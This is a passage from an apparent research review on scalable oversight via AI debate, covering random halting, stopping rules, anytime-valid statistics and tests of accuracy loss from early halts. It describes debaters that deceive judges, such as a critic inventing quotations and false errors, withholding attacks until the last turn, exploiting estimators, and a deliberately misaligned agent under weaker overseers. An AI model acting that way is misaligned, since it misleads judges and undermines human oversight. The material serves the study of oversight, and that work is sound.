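Random halts also discourage honest arguments that take several turns. Suppose a critic has found a real error but needs three turns to explain it, and the explanation also wins 20% of the time when cut short and 90% when finished. The incentive to try it disappears at the same 3/7. Debaters might then make claims that sound strong in one turn and neglect the arguments that most need a debate.

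A critic could protect a slow argument by naming the wrong step first and proving the error afterwards. If this raises its chance of winning a halted debate from 20% to 40%, the argument is worth making until the chance of a halt, q, reaches 60%. A q of 50% would then deter the back-stab without deterring the honest critic. But critics can also name an error that doesn't exist. With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues' critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. An early halt would favour such claims if they take one turn to make and several to refute, as with the stalling in feature debates.

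Some debate formats also depend on reaching the end. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) describes debates that narrow to one part of an argument in each round, and the judge decides who won the last round. If the verdict comes earlier, the judge has to rule on a broader claim that it may be unable to assess. In prover-estimator debate, stopping before the last round can reward lying.

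A calculation like the one above shows which strategy earns more reward, but not which one training will produce. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that agents in prover-estimator games settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. They conclude that good incentives in theory do not reliably lead to good behaviour under gradient-based training.

Nobody seems to have tested whether random halting prevents the back-stab. A first test could be fairly cheap, since Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of their four-turn training cost about $250.

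### Simultaneous statements and penalties

Wells and colleagues suggest two other changes, simultaneous final statements and a large penalty for spurious critiques, but had tested neither when they published their update.

With simultaneous final statements, each side writes its last turn without seeing the other's, so neither has the advantage of replying last. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used two simultaneous turns. But its debaters argued for assigned answers about a story that the judge could not read, so it does not show whether the format would stop a critic from agreeing first and attacking later.

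Simultaneous statements do not stop debaters from saving arguments for the end, as a researcher pointed out in the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). A halt before the final statements could leave the same misleading transcript. Still, if every round were simultaneous, a halt between rounds would leave both sides with the same number of statements. Random halting would give debaters a reason not to hold arguments back, so the two changes might work better together.

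The main proposal in that post is to ban new arguments in the closing speeches, as American competitive debating does. A critic that had found nothing wrong in its first turn could not produce an error in its last. This would help with early halts because objections would come earlier, but it depends on the judge enforcing the rule, and a judge swayed by capital letters may not. Another option in the same discussion is to let a debater give up some of its reward for an extra round to answer a late attack, but an outside halt may leave no time for one.

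A penalty for spurious critiques has to be large if the proposer can rarely expose them. Suppose a spurious critique raises the critic's chance of winning from 60% to 90%, and the proposer exposes it 30% of the time. To deter the critic, the penalty must exceed the reward for winning a debate. The proposer also has a reason to call every critique spurious, so someone has to decide which ones really are. In a halted debate, the last critique may escape the penalty because the proposer had no chance to answer it.

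Kenton and colleagues tested a related idea by using known answers to reward Bob, the critic, for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob learned this only slowly, although in a separate test he learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was therefore hard even with known answers, which are not available for tasks that people cannot check.

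Developers could instead leave the critic untrained, so that it never learns to save its attack for the last turn. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable gain in the proposer's accuracy from optimising the critic as well as the proposer, though its samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary training runs, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment selected among existing answers, whereas a proposer in a long training run has time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses.

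## How can an overseer decide when to stop?

An overseer who chooses when to stop can take the current answer into account, which saves time on easy questions but risks stopping when a wrong answer happens to look right. A halt imposed from outside comes regardless of how good the answer is. Overseers will often face both situations, because a deadline or a safety concern can come before they meant to stop.

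When the arguments in a debate are independent, Kovařík and Carey's rule identifies the point after which the verdict can't change. With most procedures, the overseer can't be certain that the verdict is final and has to estimate whether continuing is worth the time.

### The value of another round

*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) describes a monitor that checks the current answer and uses records of past runs to predict how much another step would improve it. The monitor lets the algorithm continue as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the time it would take.

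Suppose a debate can last up to three rounds, and its quality is the percentage chance of a correct verdict. The overseer counts each round as a loss equal to 3 points of quality. The table shows two kinds of debate.

| Rounds | Steady debate: quality | After subtracting time | Slow start: quality | After subtracting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 70 | 67 | 61 | 58 |
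| 2 | 75 | 69 | 75 | 69 |
| 3 | 76 | 67 | 76 | 67 |

In the steady debate, the rounds add 10, 5 and 1 points, so the overseer should stop after the second. In the debate with a slow start, the first round adds only 1 point. An overseer who looks only one round ahead would never begin and so would miss the large gain in round two. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that looking one step ahead is enough if checking carries no penalty, gains never grow from one step to the next, and the penalty for time never shrinks. Otherwise, the overseer has to work backwards from the last possible step to find the best plan.

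Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, tested both of the 2001 methods on route-planning problems with 50 to 90 cities. Looking one step ahead lost 34–57% of the achievable value, while planning further ahead lost 2–4%. A debate decided by a late argument, such as the expedited passport in the vacation example, also starts slowly.

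Checking also takes time, especially if a person has to do it. Suppose that after one round, half of the steady debates have reached 80 and half are still at 60. Another round would add 1 point to a debate at 80 and 9 points to one at 60. An overseer who never checks runs the second round every time and averages 69 after subtracting points for time. An overseer who checks can stop at 80 and continue at 60, and averages 70 before subtracting anything for the check itself. The check is worth 1 point, so the overseer should skip it if the time it takes is worth more than that. If another round added 4 points at 80 and 6 at 60, it would be worth running in both cases, and checking would be worth nothing because it couldn't change the decision.

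All this assumes that the overseer can tell how good an answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein note that a monitor often can't know how far an answer is from the best one, and suggest using a bound on the error instead. That would work for the half-finished sum, where the overseer can see the range of possible answers narrowing. In a debate, the overseer usually has only the judge's opinion. Choosing a training checkpoint is difficult for the same reason when there are no correct answers to test it on.

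### Why repeated looking misleads

An overseer who has only a judge's opinion might collect votes until the result looks convincing. Statisticians have warned against this since the 1940s. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, but only if the researcher tests the data once. Someone who tests repeatedly as data come in, and stops at the first significant result, will get a false positive more often than that.

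*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the standard false-positive rates for repeated comparisons of two equally effective treatments. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, and with ten it is 19%. With unlimited looks, a false positive is eventually certain. Repeated checking is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

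One remedy is to plan the number of looks at the data and make each test stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error at 5%. If an outside event halts the process after six looks, that doesn't raise the overall error, because fewer looks mean fewer chances of error. But the overseer can't add an eleventh look if the result is still unclear.

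### A score that allows stopping at any time

Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee whenever and for whatever reason the overseer stops. Ramdas and colleagues explain them through betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, can't go into debt, and plays a game that is fair or worse. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20.

An overseer can apply it to a judge's votes. Start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.4 for each vote in favour of an answer and by 0.6 for each vote against, and accept the answer if the score reaches 20. If the judge is equally likely to vote either way, each vote multiplies the score on average by

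0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1,

so the game is fair and the chance of ever accepting is at most 5%. If the judge leans against the answer, the chance is lower still.

| Votes against | Votes in favour needed | Score at acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 20.7 |
| 1 | 11 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 14 | 24.0 |

An overseer who is free to stop at any point can accept after nine straight favourable votes. One who had committed in advance to exactly five votes could accept if all five were favourable, since an undecided judge produces that result only 3% of the time. The first overseer needs four more votes because the stopping point was not fixed in advance.

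The score is also useful if someone else halts the voting before the overseer decides to stop. After six favourable votes it is about 7.5, and an undecided judge would reach a score that high at most 13% of the time. The overseer can report this figure, or resume voting later without weakening the guarantee.

The multipliers affect how quickly the score grows. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score to test whether a chosen answer is the one a model gives most often. By its formula, multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 are best when 70% of votes are in favour, and acceptance then takes roughly 40 votes. If only 60% are in favour, the score tends to shrink with these multipliers. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would work better, but still need about 150 votes. Since nobody knows the percentage in advance, *CITE* averages the scores from several pairs of multipliers.

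### Errors that all the votes share

These methods control only the chance variation in the votes. If a wrong answer contains a mistake that the judge usually misses, 90% of the votes may be in favour, and the score will pass 20 after a dozen or so votes. The overseer will have correctly concluded that the judge favours the answer, but the answer is still wrong. Using several AI judges may not help much, because many of the wrong answers in Iyengar's data fooled most of the judges.

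The votes also have to come from separate runs. A judge that votes after every turn of one debate may mostly repeat its previous verdict, so nine favourable votes could provide little more evidence than one.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a method that samples answers from a model and stops when it can certify that the model gives one of them more than half the time. A reward model sets the size of each bet in the test, so an inaccurate or hacked reward model slows certification but does not raise the rate of false certificates. In the experiments, 94.5% of the answers certified early were correct. That figure depends on the model usually being right, and Singh and Chowdhury warn that a confidently mistaken model gets its wrong answer certified quickly.

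### Adaptive stopping in multi-agent debate

Stopping after a fixed number of rounds can work as well as stopping based on how the debate is going. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) studied debates among eight copies of one model, with no separate judge. Each copy saw the answers of only two others per round, and the majority answer won. Accuracy was close to its peak in rounds two to five, although the full debates ran for 14 rounds.

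The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over five sets of questions.

| When the debate stops | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| After round 14 | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| After round 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |
| When the majority answer is stable | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| When it is stable and disagreement is low | 77.2% | 18,600 |

The differences in accuracy are small, so the main result is that the adaptive rules used more computation without giving better answers. Both rules waited for two stable transitions in a row, so they could not stop before round three. They could therefore improve on the fixed cut-off in accuracy but not in computation. However, a short cut-off is not always safe. With GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics, stopping after round three lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.3%.

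Another way to decide is to have a judge measure agreement. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) had three models debate while a fourth model call scored their agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. Wald's sequential probability ratio test then determined whether to stop. For each score, the test divides its likelihood if the debate has reached a correct answer by its likelihood if it has not, then multiplies these ratios across rounds. The debate stops when the product passes 19 or falls below 1/19.

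On grade-school mathematics, the debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and were 97% accurate, compared with 99% for five rounds. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit. The agreement score averaged 0.93 when the final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so the rule could not use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. A single vote without debate was 99% accurate on the mathematics and 94.4% on MMLU, which left little room for debate to improve accuracy on either test.

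Morandi could see the problem with MMLU in advance by checking 40 questions with known answers. An overseer should run the same check before trusting any adaptive rule. If the judge's score does not separate right answers from wrong ones, a short fixed debate takes less compute and is probably no worse.

### Letting the judge choose

The judge can also decide after each round whether to continue or vote, as in the debates run by Michael and colleagues, where a penalty for each extra round represented the time it took. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the benefit of those open-ended debates with earlier work by Parrish and others, in which single-turn debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The two studies compared debate with different baselines, so they don't show that the freedom to continue caused the difference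 in results.

A judge who votes as soon as they feel convinced is like a researcher who stops collecting data at the first significant result. Debaters may also learn to aim for that moment. Irving and colleagues avoid this by continuing the debate until one debater resigns, but that lets a stubborn debater use up the judge's time.

### Setting a threshold from past mistakes

An overseer who handles many questions can adjust the standard for accepting an answer as mistakes come to light. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published a method of this kind in May. An AI agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Weaker overseers score all the options, and the system computes

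usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for this action and for the default).

The system takes the action with the highest result. A larger λ makes the system more cautious, and if λ is large enough, the system always chooses the default.

After each decision, the system observes a loss, which is 1 if something went wrong and 0 if nothing did, and updates

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

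where α is the target rate of mistakes and η sets the size of the steps. With a target of 5%, a mistake raises λ by 0.95η and a safe decision lowers it by 0.05η, so one mistake cancels out 19 safe decisions. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of mistakes stays at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that enough caution eventually prevents harm. In their tests on software tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned stronger agent close to the target rate.

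The same update could set the minimum score at which the overseer accepts a halted debate's verdict. The threshold would rise each time the overseer accepted a wrong verdict and fall slightly otherwise. The condition about caution would hold, because the overseer would reject every verdict if the threshold were high enough. No published study seems to have tried this method.

The guarantee would limit wrong accepted answers as a share of all halted questions, though, not as a share of accepted answers. If the overseer accepts 20 of every 100 verdicts and 5 of those are wrong, the 5% target is met, yet a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over many decisions, so it is of little help if one mistake could be catastrophic. Most importantly, someone has to find out later which answers were wrong. That is realistic for software that crashes, but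 much less so for economic policy.

### What to hand over

When a procedure stops without a settled answer, the overseer can give the user a best guess, a best guess with a stated confidence, or no answer. The best choice depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. If a right answer gains the user 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and no answer scores 0, acting on an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 80% for a user who loses 4 points from a mistake and 50% for one who loses 1.

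Suppose three debates halt with answers that are 95%, 70% and 50% likely to be right. The table gives each user's expected total.

| Output | User who loses 4 points by a mistake | User who loses 1 point by a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, which the user acts on | −1.25 | 1.3 |
| Best guess with accurate confidence | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| No answer below 80% | 0.75 | 0.9 |

A stated confidence works for both users because each can apply their own threshold. But if the answer labelled 95% is only 70% likely to be right, the cautious user will act on it and lose half a point on average. An overseer should therefore check the stated confidence against how often answers were right in past debates that stopped at the same stage. Debates halted from outside need separate figures from those the overseer chose to stop, because an overseer who stops when the judge reaches 90% will catch some judges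 at a moment of unusual confidence.

Abstaining makes more sense when the confidence figures are unreliable and someone else can take over. Morandi's rule can end with a "no-consensus" result, which he suggests sending to a stronger model or a person. Singh and Chowdhury's method instead returns its best guess when the budget runs out, so the overseer needs to label that answer as uncertified. If the system was halted for suspicious behavior, accuracy figures from ordinary runs may not apply, and giving no answer is safer however confident the judge is.

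## How is the loss from early halting measured?

An overseer can measure the loss by stopping a scheme at many points on questions with known answers and comparing the results with those of runs that were given their deadline in advance. Grass and Zilberstein (1995), in *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools*, describe software that measures the quality of ordinary algorithms' results at many stopping points. The user supplies a generator of typical problems and a function that scores any intermediate result. The software runs the algorithm on many problems in small steps and records the quality after each step, which gives both the distribution and the average of quality at each running time. In one example, the algorithm sorts 200 numbers, and quality is the percentage of numbers in the right order relative to their left-hand neighbours. A half-finished debate has no such simple score, so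 the test has to rely on questions with known answers.

### A test procedure

1. Choose a few hundred tasks with known answers, and hide the answers from the judge and every other participant.
2. Fix the unit of cost, such as turns or tokens for a debate, model calls for a decomposition tree, or steps for a training run.
3. Run the scheme to its planned end without warning anyone of a halt. Then cut the same run at many points, including the very start, and force an output at each.
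4. Run the scheme again from scratch with each of these budgets announced in advance.
5. Score every output and plot accuracy against cost for both kinds of run.

Here is an invented example with 200 questions and a full budget of 8,000 tokens per question.

| | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut without warning | 60% | 68% | 74% | 76% |
| Budget announced in advance | 66% | 71% | 75% | 76% |
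| Gap | 6 points | 3 points | 1 point | 0 |

The gap between the two curves is the loss from not knowing when the halt will come. A run halted at 2,000 tokens scores 16 points lower than a full run. Six of those points are lost because the halt comes without warning, and the other ten because the run has less time.

A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model that doesn't adjust to the announced budget performs the same with or without a warning. An announcement may also fail to change how debaters argue if they trained on debates of one fixed length. For them, the fourth step means training a separate set of debaters for each length. The results should also keep the two kinds of run separate, as Wang and colleagues do with debates cut at round three and debates that ran for only three rounds.

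Testers who force an output need to set some rules in advance. They should count all computation up to the moment the answer arrives, because Wu and colleagues found that models may keep reasoning in their answers after a hard stop. They should also decide how to score unusable verdicts from the judge, since counting them as wrong produces a different curve from dropping them. When Elasky and colleagues gave their gpt-oss judge a simpler prompt, the share of debate verdicts in a readable format fell from over 99% to 87%.

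The "known" answers also need checking. Elasky and colleagues ran an automated review of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and it flagged problems in 57% of them, mostly ambiguous instructions and faulty or weak tests. In their earlier experiments on this benchmark, judges accepted 90% of the programs labeled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% after seeing only the program. They traced the difference to these problems. When a faulty test rejects a good program, a proposer can truthfully defend it and a judge who agrees is scored as wrong, so longer debates can look harmful when they are not.

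### What to record at each cut

Accuracy at each cut gives the basic curve. Four other measures add to it:

- **Area under the curve:** the average accuracy over all halting times. In the example it is 69.5% without warning and 72% with it.
- **Largest fall from an earlier peak:** how much accuracy an overseer could lose by halting later. In the example it is zero, because accuracy never falls.
- **Share of cases that go from right to wrong:** how many individual answers get worse.
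- **Calibration at the halt:** how well the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right.

Average accuracy can rise while many cases get worse. Between the last two cuts, the number of right answers rises from 148 to 152. Suppose this step fixes 16 answers and spoils 12. Average accuracy reflects only the difference of 4, so it would rise by the same 2 points if the step fixed 4 answers and spoiled none, or fixed 50 and spoiled 46.

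*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names four things that can happen to an answer between turns. "Recovery" is a change from wrong to right, "overthinking" is a change from right to wrong, "persistence" is keeping a right answer, and "stubbornness" is keeping a wrong one. The paper applies these labels to AI experts discussing a question, but a tester could also apply them to a judge's verdicts.

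Repairs and losses can both be large in real training runs. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, split the change in accuracy since the start of training into two parts:

change in accuracy = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

For each question, the attained gain is the best success rate so far minus the starting rate, and the unrecovered loss is the best rate so far minus the current rate. Both are then averaged over all questions. When Shen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 34.4%. This 10.7-point increase is the attained gain of 28.2 points minus the unrecovered loss of 17.5 points. The success rate improved without a detected decline along the way on only 6.5% of the questions. Mixing earlier successful solutions back into training reduced the unrecovered loss to 4.5 points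 and raised final accuracy to 41.3%.

Measures that use an earlier peak can easily overstate the loss, because the best of several noisy scores is often high by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at each of four cuts, and the tester collects one answer per cut. There is a 44% chance that the last answer is wrong and an earlier one was right, even though the model has not changed.

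In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected one answer per question from each of eight checkpoints. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions had a right answer at some checkpoint but a wrong one at the last. The highest figure comes from four-option science questions on which the final model scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give. Guessing at all eight checkpoints would give 65%, so 56.1% is little evidence that the model forgot anything.

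To correct for checkpoints that score highest by luck, Shen and colleagues collect many answers to each question, 160 per checkpoint in some tests, and split them at random into two halves. They find the best checkpoint on one half and measure its success rate on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. On average, this estimate is no higher than the true loss and may be lower.

For calibration, a common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 75 of them are right. Its Brier score is

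0.75 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.25 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.21.

A stated confidence of 75% would have given a Brier score of 0.19, and lower is better. The score also depends on accuracy, so the tester should also report the 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

### When should the test halt the scheme?

The average loss depends on when the halts come. The table applies three choices to the example above.

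| Halting times | Accuracy without warning | Accuracy with warning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at each of the four cuts | 69.5% | 72.0% | 2.5 points |
| Mostly early: 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 3.5 points |
| Always at the worst cut | 60% | 66% | 6 points |

Equal weights are reasonable if nobody knows when halts will come. An overseer with records of past deadlines and budgets can base the weights on those instead. The worst case matters most if a single bad answer could do serious harm.

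Evenly spaced test halts can miss the worst moment to stop. In the schedule of debates lasting 7.5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, a tester who checks once an hour would see the completed half-hour debate after one hour and the completed hour-long debate after two, but would miss that a halt at 110 minutes still leaves only the half-hour debate. Schemes that restart or finish in stages therefore need test halts just before each stage ends.

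Wu and colleagues mostly cut each model's reasoning at fixed percentages of its full length, because that length varies so much between problems. A 30% cut gives 600 tokens to a question that needs 2,000 and 6,000 tokens to one that needs 20,000, whereas a real deadline of 5,000 tokens would let the first finish and stop the second a quarter of the way through. They found similar trends with cuts at fixed token counts, but fixed counts are better for predicting the effect of a deadline.

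Neither method represents a halt prompted by suspicion, which is more likely in runs that are going wrong. A tester could simulate one by stopping each run when a monitor first raises an alarm.

### Is the difference real?

The 2-point gain in the last step of the example could easily be due to chance. Of the 200 questions, 172 have the same result at both cuts, so the comparison depends on the other 28. If the step made no difference on average, each of those 28 would be equally likely to be a repair or a loss. The sign test treats them as coin tosses, and 28 tosses split 16 to 12, or more unevenly, 57% of the time. The table adds invented numbers for the earlier steps.

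| Step | Repaired | Spoiled | Gain | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the step has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | 24 | 8 | 8 points | 0.7% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 tokens | 20 | 8 | 6 points | 3.6% |
| 6,000 to 8,000 tokens | 16 | 12 | 2 points | 57% |

For N questions, with r repaired and s spoiled, the standard error of the gain is

√(r + s − (r − s)²/N) / N.

This gives 2.6 points for the last step, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.2 to 7.2 points. The result is inconclusive, because halting before the last step might raise the score by about 3 points or lower it by about 7. If answers kept changing at the same rate, the tester would need about 2,700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for this kind of estimate. Even with 976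 programming problems, Elasky and colleagues could not reliably detect effects smaller than 3 to 5 points.

Ignoring the fact that both cuts use the same questions would weaken the comparison further, raising the standard error from 2.6 points to 4.3. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends pairing results by question and averaging several answers to each one. Without either step, a model that scores 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has to differ from another by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

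A smooth accuracy curve can also give false confidence. All its points use the same questions, so it looks smooth even if different questions would have given it a different shape. Wang compares two training runs on 500 software problems, and one run stays ahead at every step. With one answer per question, the paired difference is not statistically significant, and it becomes clear only after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. For detecting a sudden decline, it is better to average several answers from the same checkpoint, because averaging over neighbouring checkpoints could hide the decline.

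For measures without a simple formula, such as the largest fall from a peak, the tester can resample the questions by drawing 200 at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the measure varies. Each time a question is drawn, all its cuts and repeated answers have to come with it, because treating four verdicts on one debate as four independent results would make the measure look more precise than it is.

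With several cuts, some differences will look significant by chance. Holm's correction, a standard remedy, multiplies the smallest of the three chances in the table by 3 and the next by 2, which raises them to 2% and 7%. Only the first step is then still significant at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model for comparing many systems on the same questions, which a tester could apply by treating each cut as a separate system.

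To test for an upward trend, the tester can give a right answer −3 points at the first cut, −1 at the second, 1 at the third and 3 at the fourth, then average the totals over all questions. The tester then shuffles the order of the cuts within each question several thousand times. If few shuffles give an average as high as the real one, accuracy tends to rise with time. The tester also has to check each step, because a significant trend does not establish that accuracy rises at every step. For example, accuracies of 60%, 72%, 76% and 70% give a positive score even though the last step loses 6 points.

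*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two other safeguards that would suit this test. The first is to compare two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Here, those would be two sets of verdicts collected at the same cut. The second is to set in advance the largest difference that will count as none. If that limit is 3 points, the last step in the example fails the test, because its interval extends to 7.2. The overseer can't claim that stopping at 6,000 tokens is harmless just because the gain afterwards was not significant.

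### Debates, trees and checkpoints

Debate is the easiest scheme to test because the tester can save the transcripts and collect new verdicts on shortened versions. Elasky and colleagues similarly changed the judge but kept every speech the same. Testing 200 six-turn debates with seven cuts each and three verdicts per cut requires 4,200 verdicts but no new speeches. Each verdict should come from a fresh copy of the judge, since one that has already answered may stick to its earlier view. People can't forget what they have read, so different people should judge different cuts.

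The judge's instructions have to stay the same at every halting point, and even then their wording affects the measured loss. In the programming debates of Elasky and colleagues, the apparent loss from halting before the critique fell from 18.5 points to 10.1 with the simpler prompt that helped the Qwen3.5-35B judge work without a critic. It would also make sense to test the judge with and without a note that the debate was cut short.

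For a decomposition tree, the tester needs to save every call with its finishing time, rebuild the tree as it stood at each cut, and get an answer from that partial tree. The calls that combine the partial results count towards the compute used. When branches run in parallel, a small change in finishing order can leave a very different partial tree, so each cut needs several runs. If the scheme reports ranges, the tester should record how wide they are as well as how often they contain the true answer, because a very wide range is almost always correct but not much use.

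Testing checkpoints requires several complete training runs with different random seeds, because thousands of test questions can show precisely how one run behaved but not whether the next run's performance will peak at the same point. The tester should also keep the test answers out of training and out of any decision about which checkpoint to use, since the overseer won't have them in practice.

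The loss from early halting can depend heavily on whether the budget is announced in advance. Developers often lower the learning rate gradually towards the planned end of a run. A run planned for 1,000 steps may therefore produce a better model than one planned for 4,000 steps and halted at step 1,000, even on the same data.

### Tasks that nobody can check

All these tests need known answers, which the tasks that most need oversight don't have. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their results would carry over to work such as designing experiments. A tester can at least check whether the loss from halting grows as questions get harder for the judge. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, describe methods that estimate each question's difficulty along with the models' performance. If the loss rises steadily with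 difficulty, it will probably be larger on tasks beyond the test. A constant loss is more reassuring, but it could still rise once the judge can no longer follow the arguments.

Sandwiching tests the scheme on tasks that experts can check but the supervisor cannot. A non-expert supervises a model using the scheme, and experts who took no part score the result. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Irving and Askell anticipated the technique in 2019, Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and others later tested it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure as the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. In that study, a user has a model write a product specification, and an expert evaluates how well it matches what the user wanted.

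A tester could measure the loss from halting by stopping the non-expert at several points and having experts score each result without knowing at which point it was produced. This works for tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a plan. It requires experts who can recognise good work, so it can't measure the loss when the model knows more than any of them.

Sometimes no expert knows the answer but several can rule something out. A heart specialist, for example, may be sure that a patient's problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to estimate accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Suppose each question has K options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, with each equally likely to be chosen. Then

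accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the system chose the option ruled out.

With four options and a share of 8%, the estimate is 76%. For 200 questions, its standard error is 5.8 points, compared with 3.0 when the right answers are known. A halting test would therefore need almost four times as many questions to reach the same precision.

The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measures whether a scheme rewards honesty. They object to judging schemes by the judge's accuracy, because a judge who simply believes everything would score well with today's mostly truthful models. In a small trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Their alternative is to have an AI system argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, and calculate

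log(judge's belief in the true answer when the system argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the system argues for that).

If these beliefs are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a score of 0, because lying is rewarded as much as telling the truth. A tester could calculate this score at each halting point to see whether an early halt removes the reward for honesty. In the benchmark's demonstration, on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, the planned number of turns made no significant difference. The benchmark needs questions with known answers, and it assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that lies without being told to.
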